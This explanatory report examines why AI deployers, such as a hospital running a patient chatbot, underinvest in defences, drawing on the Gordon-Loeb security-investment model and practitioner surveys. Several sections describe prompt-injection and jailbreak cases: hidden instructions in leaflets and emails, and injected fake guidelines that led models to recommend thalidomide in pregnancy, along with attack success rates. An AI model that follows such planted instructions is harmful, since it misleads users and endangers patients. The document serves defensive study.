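# Why organisations that deploy AI underinvest in defending it against attack

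## Deployers, jailbreaks and the defences a deployer can buy

An organisation that deploys an AI system takes on a security problem. People can get a chatbot to do things its owner has forbidden, or plant instructions that the chatbot reads and follows. Adversarial robustness is how well a system keeps behaving as intended when someone deliberately tries to make it misbehave. Improving it costs money, and many organisations that use AI spend little on it. Whether they are underinvesting, meaning that more spending on security would be worth the cost, depends on what the attacks can do, what the defences cost and how well they work.

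Several firms usually stand between a model's makers and its users. For example, a hospital might want a chatbot to answer patients' questions on its website. A developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains the underlying large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce fluent replies. A vendor turns that model into a medical chatbot, connects it to the appointment system and sells it. A deployer uses the system in its own work or offers it to its customers. In this example, the hospital is the deployer and the patient is the user.

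Everyone along this chain makes security decisions. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, the vendor picks the model and adds filters, and the hospital decides what the chatbot may access and who monitors it. The hospital has no say in the developer's decisions. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, a note for corporate buyers from the consultancy Forrester, describes the developer's safeguards as a control that the buyer depends on but does not operate.

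### Why accuracy tests miss attacks

A hospital choosing a chatbot will probably ask how often it gets things wrong, and the answer is an average over ordinary questions. An attacker looks for a question that makes the chatbot fail, and once he finds one he can use it again. A chatbot that errs on one ordinary question in a thousand may therefore fail every time he uses it.

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, showed that harmful training can greatly change a model's medical advice while barely changing its score on a standard test. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on answers to real patient notes, using sound answers for one version and deliberately harmful ones for another. The first version recommended vaccination in 99.5% of test cases and the second in 20.4%, yet they scored 81.9% and 78.9% on MedQA,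 a standard set of medical questions. In a second pair, tested on dangerous drug combinations, the sound version recommended them in 0.5% of cases and the harmful one in 60.2%, while their MedQA scores differed by less than a point.

Few outsiders could tamper with the training of a hospital's chatbot, but Yang and colleagues got much the same effect by putting malicious instructions in the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers. The instructions cut the rate at which GPT-4o recommended vaccines from 88.1% to 6.5%.

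### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and evasion

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do something its developer or deployer has forbidden. For example, if the hospital has told its chatbot to discuss only hospital matters, a patient could jailbreak it by asking for a story about the waiting room that includes a limerick about football.

Prompt injection works through instructions hidden in material that the model reads, such as a document or web page. A patient might upload a leaflet that contains, in white letters on a white background, an instruction to finish every summary with a pancake recipe. The injection has worked if the patient asks for a summary and the model adds the recipe. Anthropic gives a more harmful example in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the developer's safety report on the new model), in which an email contains hidden instructions for an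 AI assistant to forward a month of internal messages. The same email, sent to a thousand inboxes, can reach every assistant that summarises it.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections differ in who is at risk. A jailbreak is carried out by the user, who is often the one who reads the forbidden answer. The user is more likely to be the victim of an injection, and may not know that someone else influenced the reply. Usage of the terms varies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses "direct" prompt injection for a user's attempts to override higher-priority instructions, which overlaps with jailbreaking, and "indirect" for instructions in third-party content.

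Evasion is an older attack than jailbreaking and targets programs that classify images. The attacker changes the pixels in a photograph of a cat too slightly for a person to notice, and the program labels it a dog. Software that reads hospital scans is vulnerable to the same attack in principle, but the attacker first has to get access to the image, whereas a jailbreak only requires typing a prompt.

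### What a deployer can buy or do

The cheapest measure is a good system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with and without the system prompt from its consumer site. In long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model responded appropriately 60% of the time without the prompt (plus or minus 14 points) and 94% with it. Across all the topics tested, the prompt raised refusals of harmless requests from zero to 0.34%. A hospital whose vendor connects straight to the model and writes no such instructions gets the model's behaviour without the prompt.

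Beyond that, the hospital has these options:

- Narrow permissions. The hospital can let the chatbot answer questions and book appointments while keeping it away from records and prescriptions. There is little to pay, but a chatbot that cannot see a record cannot answer questions about it. Anthropic regards any agent (an AI system that takes actions) as exposed if it can both read private data and act for the user. The security firm Penligent summarises OpenAI's guidance of March 2026 in similar terms: design the system so that a successful manipulation can do only limited damage.
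- Input and output filters. These are separate programs that inspect what goes into the model and what comes out. The money need not be large. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million tokens (word fragments) read and $40 per million written, so even a top model that checked a 1,000-token message and returned a 50-token verdict would add about one cent. Watching everything an agent does is dearer, and OpenAI reports a "significant compute cost" for monitoring of that kind. Then there are false alarms. The filters described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) triggered in under 5% of sessions, and some of those requests were harmless. In a hospital, a wrongly blocked question may come from a patient who needed the answer.
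- Red-teaming, which means testing the system by attacking it with the owner's permission. It costs fees and delays the launch, and the hospital ought to repeat it when the vendor changes the model. A long list of successful attacks can also mislead. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that it may hold one attack many times over, and reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.
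- Logging. A record of conversations lets the hospital work out afterwards what went wrong. It stops nothing by itself, somebody has to read it, and a store of medical conversations is one more thing to protect.
- Human review. A nurse or pharmacist who approves each reply is a strong check on a dangerous drug recommendation. It is also the costliest item here, in salaries and in waiting time, and it removes much of the reason for having a chatbot. Reviewing only the replies that mention medicines would be a compromise.
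- An incident plan. The hospital decides in advance who can switch the chatbot off, what patients will use instead and who contacts those who received bad advice. This takes staff hours, plus a rehearsal if the plan is to be any good.
- Contract terms. The vendor can promise to report attacks, fix faults within a set time, admit the hospital's testers and bear part of any loss. Such terms mean legal work and perhaps a higher price, and a small hospital may not have the bargaining power to get them.

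### Prompt injection and medical advice

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (*JAMA Network Open*, December 2025), Lee, Jun and colleagues tested what injection could do to a chatbot like the hospital's. They wrote 12 clinical scenarios, including ones with a diabetic patient and a pregnant woman with nausea, and ran each as a scripted conversation of six turns. In half of the runs, software altered the patient's message at the third turn, before the model received it. Some of the added text encouraged the model to recommend a product, such as red ginseng, in terms that suited the patient's case. For the most dangerous drugs, the added text included invented meta-analyses or guideline extracts. An attack counted as successful if the model recommended the unsafe treatment at the fourth turn.

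The models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-flash-lite and Claude-3-haiku, which are all small and cheap and, according to Lee and colleagues, common in health services with few resources. Each model was tested three times on twelve scenarios, giving 108 conversations with an attack, and another 108 ran without one. The attacks succeeded in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%), while the models gave unsafe advice in 4 of the 108 without an attack. The attacks succeeded every time against the OpenAI and Google models, and in 30 of 36 conversations against Anthropic's, which refused in all three attempts to recommend thalidomide, a drug notorious for causing birth defects, to the pregnant patient. At the sixth turn, after the scripted patient had asked about safety, the unsafe advice still stood in 75 of the 108 attacked conversations.

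For scenarios that the clinicians on the team classed as extremely high in harm, the paper reports a success rate of 91.7%, or 33 of 36. But it lists five scenarios in this class, which makes 45 conversations. The figures for the top two classes look swapped, in which case the correct rate is 42 of 45, or 93.3%.

A smaller follow-up in October 2025 tested the strongest models of the day on the thalidomide scenario alone. This time the researchers simulated malicious code in the patient's browser that added hidden instructions to the first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five.

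These results come from a small simulation with no real patients, and no clinician reviewed the replies. The attacker also had a lot of access. Someone who controls a patient's browser could simply change the chatbot's answer on the screen, although going through the model produces fluent advice that fits the patient and holds up under further questions. Lee and colleagues think compromised browser extensions and plug-ins make the threat realistic. Still, the 94.4% success rate applies only once such an attack is under way. To estimate its expected loss, the chance of a successful attack multiplied by the damage it would do, a hospital also needs to know how often attackers try, which the experiment was not designed to measure.

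### How far current models resist

Models have improved a good deal since. In February 2026, according to Anthropic figures reported by VentureBeat, a single injection attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a computer through its screen. Within 200 attempts, at least one succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. (If every attempt had the same independent chance *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which passes 78.6% at the eighth attempt. The much slower rise suggests that some test cases broke easily and others hardly at all.) In September, Anthropic reported two successes in 2,800 attempts on screen-control tasks against Fable 5.1. The two tests may differ in detail, but the improvement is clear.

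OpenAI's figures have also improved. In the company's automated tests, GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23%, and 99.99% of direct ones. About one indirect injection in 480 still got through.

How often attacks succeed depends heavily on whether the attacker can adapt. On a fixed set of 1,804 known attacks compiled by the testing firm Gray Swan, an attacker with 15 tries succeeded against Fable 5.1 1.0% of the time. Among other developers' models, the lowest rate was 9.2% and most were between 24% and 53%. But Anthropic cautions that fixed sets can give a false sense of security, so it also tests against attacking programs that learn from their failures. The table gives the results of those tests for Fable 5.1, except that the web-browsing attacks were ones red-teamers had developed against an earlier model.

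| Task | Attempts that succeed, no injection filters | Attempts that succeed, with filters | Test cases broken at least once, with filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Screen control | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The stronger coding attacker had 200 tries at each case and had trained on the same cases. Real attackers rarely have either advantage, as Anthropic points out, so 56.87% is closer to a stress-test result than to a forecast. When a request triggers Fable 5.1's filter against misuse for hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Every successful attack in that test went through the older model, so the misuse filter had exposed the system to these attacks. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to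 a successful attack.

Adaptive jailbreaks also succeed more often than fixed ones. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers automated attacks on Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests. Disguises such as ciphers and role-play templates almost never worked. Most of the confirmed jailbreaks came from programs that rewrote the request after each refusal, usually within a step or two. On OpenAI's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Those tests leave out the filters that surround a model in use, so they understate the protection a customer gets.

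Developers can fix a particular vulnerability quickly, but no defence on the market is complete. Fable 5 was reported jailbroken within days of its release in June 2026 (Schneier on Security, *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, 2026). By 1 July, a new filter was blocking the technique that had prompted US export controls on the model in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, 2026), but that figure covers only one technique. Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" that June (Poireault, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, 2026). Later in the year, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of attacks on office tasks, recorded successful attacks against the leading models of every provider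 it covered. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks and so has an interest in the result, but the developers' own figures are consistent with it.

The hospital may not benefit from much of this progress. Tests of indirect injection concern instructions in documents and web pages, but the altered messages in the *JAMA Network Open* experiment reached the model as the patient's own words, which there is much less reason to treat as suspect. A better model also helps only once the vendor switches to it. If a chatbot still runs on a small model from 2024 because that model is cheap and scores well enough on medical questions, it is about as easy to manipulate as the model was when Lee and colleagues tested it.

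## When low spending is underinvestment

A hospital that spends nothing on defending its chatbot may be making a mistake, but the size of the budget does not show it. Low spending has three possible explanations, and different evidence would support each of them:

- Misjudgement. Attacks would cost the hospital more than the defences would, and nobody there has noticed. It is underinvesting even by its own standards. One sign would be that no one has ever estimated the loss. Another would be a budget that jumps after an attack that told the hospital nothing new about the danger.
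- Externality. An externality is a cost that falls on people other than the one who decides how much to spend. The hospital may have judged its own losses correctly while patients stand to bear most of the harm. The evidence to look for is who paid after past incidents, and whether hospitals spend more once they have to compensate patients.
- Low threat. Hardly anyone wants to attack the chatbot, or an attack could do little damage, so spending little is right. The most useful evidence would be a count of attempts against poorly defended chatbots. If nobody attacks the well-defended ones, the defences may be the reason.

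Surveys of what companies know about attacks do not show whether low spending is underinvestment. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, cite a survey in which only 6 of 28 companies were ready to assign staff to making their models robust. They add that most practitioners are unfamiliar with the whole subject. These companies could be misjudging the threat, but a company that nobody attacks has little reason to study attacks, so a low threat would produce the same survey results.

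### The Gordon-Loeb model

To say that a hospital spends too little, one needs an estimate of the right amount. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out the best-known way to calculate it. They consider a single organisation that faces one kind of attack and decides once how much to spend. The calculation uses these quantities:

- *t*, the chance that someone attacks during the period
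- *λ*, the money the organisation loses if the attack succeeds
- *L* = *tλ*, the potential loss
- *v*, the vulnerability, which is the chance that an attack succeeds if the organisation spends nothing extra
- *z*, the extra spending on security
- *S*(*z*, *v*), the chance that an attack succeeds after that spending

Without extra spending the expected loss is *vL*. Spending *z* reduces it to *S*(*z*, *v*)*L*, so the net benefit is

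[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*.

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar makes an attack less likely to succeed, but by a smaller amount than the dollar before, and that no finite sum makes a vulnerable system perfectly safe. The net benefit is greatest when one more dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar, or −(∂*S*/∂*z*)*L* = 1. Another dollar saves more than it costs only when spending is below that level.

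To get actual amounts, one needs a formula for *S*. The simpler of the two that Gordon and Loeb use is

*S*(*z*, *v*) = *v* / (*αz* + 1)^*β*,

where *α* and *β* describe how effective the spending is. The best amount to spend is then

*z* = [(*vαβL*)^(1/(*β*+1)) − 1] / *α*,

or zero if *vαβL* is 1 or less. In that case even the first dollar saves no more than a dollar.

### A worked example

Suppose an attack on a hospital's chatbot has a 20% chance of success (*v* = 0.2), *α* = 0.00005 per dollar, and *β* = 1. With these invented numbers, spending $20,000 would cut the chance to 10%, and spending $60,000 instead would cut it to 5%.

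Suppose the hospital faces a 10% chance of an attack that would cost it $10 million if it worked. Its potential loss is $1 million, and the best amount to spend is (√10 − 1)/0.00005, or about $43,000. The table shows how this amount changes with the potential loss.

| Potential loss | Expected loss with no spending | Best spending | Chance that an attack then succeeds | Expected loss that remains |
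|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $20,000 | $0 | 20% | $20,000 |
| $1 million | $200,000 | $43,246 | 6.3% | $63,246 |
| $5 million | $1 million | $121,421 | 2.8% | $141,421 |

The table covers all three explanations for low spending. Suppose the hospital's own potential loss is $1 million, and patients and others would bear another $4 million. Spending about $121,000 would be best for everyone combined, but a hospital that counts only its own losses will stop at $43,000. Spending the other $78,000 would save the hospital only $35,000, although it would save other people $140,000. If this hospital spends nothing, $43,000 of the shortfall comes from misjudgement, which is the only part better information would fix, and $78,000 comes from the externality.

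In the low-threat case, the damage is still $10 million and only the hospital is assumed to lose anything. If the chance of an attack is 1%, the potential loss is $100,000 and the best spending is zero. This is the threshold for spending anything, because the first dollar saves exactly one dollar. If the chance is 50%, the potential loss is $5 million and the best spending is $121,000. So a hospital that knew exactly how weak its chatbot was, but not how often people attack such chatbots, could justify any budget from zero to $121,000.

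Outsiders' losses are also hard to estimate. *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, which extends the model, uses court cases to gauge roughly how large these losses are and how much of them the law makes firms pay.

### How far the 37% rule holds

Gordon and Loeb's most famous result is that the best spending never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss. It is often much lower. When *β* = 1 the maximum is 25%, and in the example the best spending is 22% of the expected loss for a potential loss of $1 million and 12% for one of $5 million. A hospital with an expected loss of $1 million and a security budget of $121,000 may look negligent even though it is spending the right amount.

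Gordon and Loeb proved the rule for two families of formulas and left open whether it held more widely. It holds whenever each extra dollar removes the same or a smaller percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before. At the best *z*, one more dollar saves one dollar out of a remaining expected loss of *SL*, so it removes a fraction 1/(*SL*) of the risk. Every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction, so ln(*v*/*S*) is at least *z*/(*SL*). This means that *z* is at most *vL* × (*S*/*v*) ln(*v*/*S*). Because *x* ln(1/*x*) is never greater than 1/*e*, *z* is at most *vL*/*e*.

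The rule can fail when enough spending would remove a threat completely. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson (2006) used the formula *v*(1 − *z*/*b*)^*k*, in which spending *b* dollars does this, and found cases where the best spending comes close to 50% of the expected loss. When he dropped a technical condition about the smoothness of the curve, he got arbitrarily close to 100%. Some chatbot defences do seem to remove a threat completely. If a hospital takes away its chatbot's access to prescriptions, nobody can use the chatbot to forge one, and that might be worth paying nearly the whole expected loss.

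Under the other formula that Gordon and Loeb tried, *S* = *v*^(*αz*+1), the best level of spending rises with vulnerability (*v*) and then falls, because very weak systems are so expensive to protect. With *α* = 0.00001 and a potential loss of $400,000, spending is worthwhile only if *v* is between about 0.1 and 0.7. Attacks on the small models that Lee and colleagues tested succeeded in 94% of conversations, so by this formula a hospital might do best to leave such a chatbot undefended. In practice, it could also switch to a better model or turn the chatbot off, but the formula doesn't include those options.

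As Willemson points out, there is no reason to think that any of these formulas describes a real defence. Other assumptions also matter:

- Spending comes in small amounts, with no fixed costs. A red-teaming contract may have a minimum fee. In the $1 million example, spending the best amount leaves the hospital about $94,000 better off, so a fixed cost above that would make it better to do nothing.
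- The organisation cares only about average losses. A hospital that a single attack could bankrupt ought to spend more than the model recommends, and Gordon and Loeb explicitly exclude catastrophic losses.
- There is one threat to one system. In reality a single purchase, such as better logging, may protect several systems at once.

The model is still useful for showing what one would need to know. For a hospital with a chatbot, the largest unknown is probably *t*, the chance that someone attacks, which depends mostly on who would gain from an attack.

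### Who would gain from attacking medical AI

*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) argues that some people have a strong financial reason to fool medical AI. It looks mainly at American health insurance, in which doctors and hospitals send insurers billions of claims a year. These providers want to be paid as much as possible, while insurers want to pay as little as possible and increasingly use machine learning to check the claims. Providers who can fool the software can therefore get paid more.

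Many providers already shape their claims to suit the insurer. Some upcode, which means billing for a more expensive service than the one they performed. Other practices are harder to condemn. The Endocrine Society, a medical association, advised doctors not to bill for "metabolic syndrome" in obese patients, because insurers would probably reject the claim. It suggested listing the conditions that make up the syndrome instead, all of which the patient does have. Finlayson and colleagues estimate total medical fraud at $250 billion a year, and suggest that software could find profitable combinations of codes automatically.

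They also describe how an arms race might develop over images. An insurer might pay for removing a mole only if its software classifies a photograph of the mole as cancerous. A dishonest doctor might first submit pictures of other patients' moles, and the insurer could respond by checking that each picture shows the right patient. The doctor could then alter the right patient's picture so slightly that no human would notice. In the researchers' own test, such a change made the software classify a harmless mole as malignant with 100% confidence, when it had called the original picture benign with over 99% confidence. Rotating a picture can also work, and a dermatologist can say that he happened to hold the camera at that angle.

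Attackers may have motives other than insurance fraud. A company running a drug trial could alter the scans taken after treatment so that the drug appears to work. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) cites a median revenue of $1.67 billion for a cancer drug four years after approval. A doctor might also cheat for the patient's sake, by adding phrases to a record so that an algorithm approves painkillers the patient badly needs.

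In all these cases the attacker already has access to the input, because the doctor takes the photograph and writes the record, and the company collects the scans. A fooled insurer loses its own money, so it has good reason to pay for defences. But if a regulator approves a useless drug because someone altered the scans, most of the harm falls on patients.

The motives for attacking a hospital's chatbot look weaker. Yang and colleagues suggest that drug companies, healthcare providers and other groups might manipulate medical language models to advance their own interests. A seller of red ginseng would benefit if chatbots recommended it, but would have to reach many patients to earn much, and could buy advertisements instead. An attacker could gain far more from a chatbot that can approve payments or read records than from one that only answers questions.

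Finlayson and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that nobody had yet found a sophisticated attack of this kind in health care. Six years later, Raff and colleagues wrote that health institutions still did not seem to suffer from them. This is some evidence that the threat is low, because insurers look hard for fraud, but it is not very strong evidence, because the attacks would be difficult to spot. Specialists disagree about borderline scans, so if a cheat altered only those, the wrong results could be mistaken for honest disagreement.

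### Whether to wait

Strong motives do not necessarily mean that hospitals should act at once. Finlayson and colleagues discuss the "procrastination principle" from the early internet, whose designers kept the network simple and flexible by leaving many problems for users to solve as they came up. Acting early might make medical AI more resilient, but it might also commit hospitals to defences against the wrong attacks and to clumsy rules that hold back useful technology.

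They think that withholding vulnerable algorithms until they are resilient might do more harm than good, because the algorithms could help many patients. They prefer modest steps, such as having hospitals compute a digital fingerprint of each image when it is taken, so that investigators can later check whether anyone altered it. This would detect a doctor's edits to the file, but not manipulation while the image is being taken, such as tilting the camera.

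Waiting to invest in defences is safe only for organisations that can add them quickly later, and hospitals usually cannot. In 2013 most American hospitals were still using a system of diagnostic codes published in 1978, although a new version had come out in 1990. The 2018 paper cites estimates that the change cost large medical centres up to $20 million each and could take up to 15 years. A hospital that expects a similar delay should start work on defences well before it expects attacks. Chatbots are easier to update, because the vendor can change the model or add a filter without requiring the hospital to replace equipment. Anthropic, for example, blocked a known jailbreak of Fable 5 within weeks. Waiting is therefore easier to justify for a chatbot than for software built into a scanner.

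Gordon and Loeb's original model cannot be used to decide when to spend, because the organisation in it decides only once. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) explains that later versions include timing, and adds attacks that come in clusters. Jailbreaks seem likely to cluster, because once a prompt works against one hospital's chatbot, other attackers can try it against every hospital that bought the same product. A hospital that planned to wait for the first attack before spending may get dozens in the same week.

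### Why most companies may not need robust models

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies have no immediate need for robust models, which are trained to resist manipulated inputs. Such training can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, and the resulting model is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs.

They compare the costs with a simple model. Let *A* be the accuracy of the ordinary model, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *d* the accuracy lost by making the model robust. (They write *z* for this loss, which here already means spending.) They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model makes no more mistakes on attacked inputs than on others. If all mistakes cost the same and training is free, the robust model is better only when

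*d* < *Ap*.

For example, if the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, the robust model's accuracy has to be within a hundredth of a percentage point of the ordinary model's.

The result changes a good deal if attacks do more damage than ordinary mistakes. When a successful attack costs *k* times as much, the condition becomes

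*d* < *kpA* / (1 − *p* + *kp*).

If a mistake on an attack costs 100 times as much as any other mistake (*k* = 100) and one input in 10,000 is an attack, the robust model can lose up to 0.94 percentage points of accuracy and still be worth using. That is almost the same limit as when 1% of inputs are attacks and all mistakes cost the same. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude. They give the example of a fraudulent loan, where the borrower has already moved the money to a country that will not help recover it.

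Much of their argument is about the attacker's effort. Someone who can alter a hospital scan could more easily alter the patient's record, which would have the same effect. In one set of experiments they cite, attacks that always worked when the attacker had full knowledge of the model succeeded at most 33% of the time when the attacker had to guess some details. They expect criminals to keep using ransomware against hospitals, because fooling a hospital's AI takes more work and pays less.

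The point about records is weaker against a dishonest doctor. If an insurer asks for a photograph because it does not trust the record, altering the record would not help the doctor. The argument about effort is also weaker for chatbots, because jailbreaks take so little effort. Raff and colleagues themselves class evasion attacks as realistic when the attacker has only ordinary access to a system. They also chose the values behind their classification by judgement, not by measuring how often attacks occur.

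They favour cheaper measures around the model, such as making users register, regularly checking a random sample of its outputs, and having a person approve changes. These resemble the logging, human review and narrow permissions that a hospital could apply to its chatbot. The hospital would not train a robust language model itself, and the developer that does can spread the cost over millions of users.

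The same inequality also shows whether a filter is worthwhile. Suppose a filter stops every attack but wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless questions, on a chatbot that is 95% accurate. If a wrongly blocked question, an ordinary mistake and a successful attack all do the same harm, the filter is worthwhile when more than one question in 190 is an attack. If an attack does 100 times as much harm, the threshold falls to one in 19,000. A hospital can easily believe that fewer than one in 190 of its users are attackers, but it would need good logs to be confident that fewer than one in 19,000 are.

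Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments, for banks and other financial institutions, and for successful companies whose models other firms build into their products. The last group would include the developer of a hospital's chatbot and probably the vendor. So even on their view, someone in the supply chain should pay for robustness, though it may not be the hospital.

### How real attackers behave

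Studies of attackers' methods give the sceptics some support. Many academic attacks use gradients, which measure how each small change to an input would affect the model's output. Apruzzese and colleagues, a team from industry and academia, called their 2023 paper *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), the team could not identify a single real attacker who used gradients.

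The evidence is similar for network intrusion detection software. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) says that outsiders usually cannot see such a system's gradients or send it test queries. It concludes that most defences against gradient attacks cost a lot and achieve little in this setting. But it reports Apruzzese and colleagues' view that the most practical attacks are simple changes made without knowledge of the model.

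This is a good argument against buying protection from elaborate attacks. It does not show that AI systems are safe, because attackers who prefer simple methods might well use jailbreaks, which don't require gradients.

Raff and colleagues describe how such attackers used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past the facial recognition at a Chinese government tax office, and obtained $77 million with false invoices. They had the motive that Finlayson and colleagues emphasise, because fooling the software led directly to a payment. Raff and colleagues propose registering people in person and giving them cryptographic keys, which would cost much less than a more robust face-recognition model.

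### Attacks made with AI and attacks on deployed AI

In late 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned repeatedly about AI and cyberattacks. Its warnings mostly concern criminals using AI to break into ordinary computer systems, rather than attacks on deployed AI, such as jailbreaking a hospital's chatbot. A rise in one kind of attack does not by itself show a rise in the other.

On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks made with AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It said attackers had combined hacking software, originally written for red-teaming, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. This made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses involved were new, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities.

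This fits the view that attackers use cheap methods that already work. It also suggests that a hospital with little money should usually fix its ordinary weaknesses first. A hospital that leaves old servers unpatched is probably underinvesting in security, even if it is right to spend little on defending its chatbot. According to another NCSC publication, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors want. If criminals mainly want ransoms, they can use AI to collect more of them without interacting with a victim's chatbot.

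The rise could still affect deployed AI. If more ordinary intrusions succeeded, attackers would have more chances to tamper with a patient's browser, as in Lee and colleagues' follow-up experiment. AI also makes jailbreaking less work, since a program can keep rewriting a refused request and trying again for hours.

The quick jailbreak of Fable 5 shows that people attack AI systems in use, but it is better evidence of the threat to developers than of the threat to hospitals. Someone who wants a powerful model's forbidden abilities has little reason to look for them in a hospital's chatbot, which may run on a smaller model.

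The NCSC's reports show most clearly that the chance of an attack can change while a budget stays the same. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said, "For decades we have collectively got away with tech on the cheap" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). On this account, the weaknesses were there all along, and AI has made them much easier to find and exploit. In early November, officials saw software companies fixing far more flaws than before, but experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). A warning of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks came three weeks later.

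In the worked example, the hospital was right to spend nothing while the chance of an attack was 1%. If cheaper tools raise the chance to 10%, it should spend $43,000, even though its chatbot and possible losses have not changed. A budget that was correct when the hospital set it may therefore be too low a year later.

A record without attacks is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Being 95% confident that a hospital's chance of an attempted attack is at most 1% a year would take about 300 hospital-years without one, such as 100 similar hospitals over three years (0.99^300 is about 0.05). All of the hospitals would have to keep logs and read them, because an injected instruction can easily go unnoticed. The result would apply only to chatbots that do the same job, so a hospital that has had no trouble with a chatbot that gives out visiting hours has learned very little about what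 will happen once the chatbot can order drugs.

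## What organisations that deploy AI do about attacks

Most of the evidence on how organisations defend their AI comes from asking their staff. When researchers began doing this around 2020, companies typically used models they had trained themselves, for tasks such as forecasting sales or sorting images, and hardly any had built defences. Recent surveys mostly ask instead whether anyone checks an AI tool before staff start using it, so it is hard to tell from surveys whether deployed AI has become any harder to manipulate.

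### The first surveys, 2020 to 2022

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations about attacks on systems that learn from data (*Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2020). Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees. Ten were cybersecurity firms and five were in health care. At each organisation, the team spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person.

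The paper's introduction reports that 25 of the 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their models. Its findings give the figure as 22 of 25, because three government bodies did not give a satisfactory answer. Both figures are nearly nine in ten. Only five organisations claimed a working knowledge of such attacks. Six were ready to assign staff to the problem, a figure that Raff and colleagues cite, and all six were large companies or government bodies. One security analyst worried more about malware and fraudulent emails, and said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

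Many analysts assumed that popular free software for building models, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, already resisted attack. Ten organisations rented machine learning from a cloud provider, and one respondent expected the provider to make it robust against attack. A hospital that buys a chatbot from a vendor is in much the same position as these organisations.

Later in 2020, Boenisch, Battis and colleagues ran an online survey of people who work with machine learning for *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (2021). Of the 1,471 people who clicked on the link, 83 non-students finished the questionnaire. Among respondents, 24% had never heard of any of the four kinds of attack listed, although 65% called securing their models important or very important. Those who thought it important knew no more about it than the rest (the correlation was 0.07), nor did people who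 handled personal data.

In a survey by Boenisch and colleagues, some respondents from companies of every size said that nobody was responsible for securing the models. Several relied on their cloud provider without asking what it did. Asked what had changed because of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, one person replied "checked some boxes in AWS", Amazon's cloud service. Practitioners may know even less than these answers suggest, since the survey was unpaid and probably attracted people interested in the subject.

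Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners, of whom 24 (17.3%) had seen someone get round an AI system or workflow. Only five of the incidents they described (3.6% of the sample) clearly concerned attacks on machine learning itself. Two of those were errors by self-driving cars that the respondents doubted anyone had caused on purpose. In another, workers who labelled training data at a partner company felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. Many of the other incidents were data breaches and ordinary intrusions, or were described in too little detail to classify.

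Grosse and colleagues also counted each organisation's protective measures, such as documentation and incident response plans. Organisations tended to have more measures if someone had already got round their AI, if the respondent expected an attack, or if the organisation had used models in production for longer. The number of employees made no significant difference.

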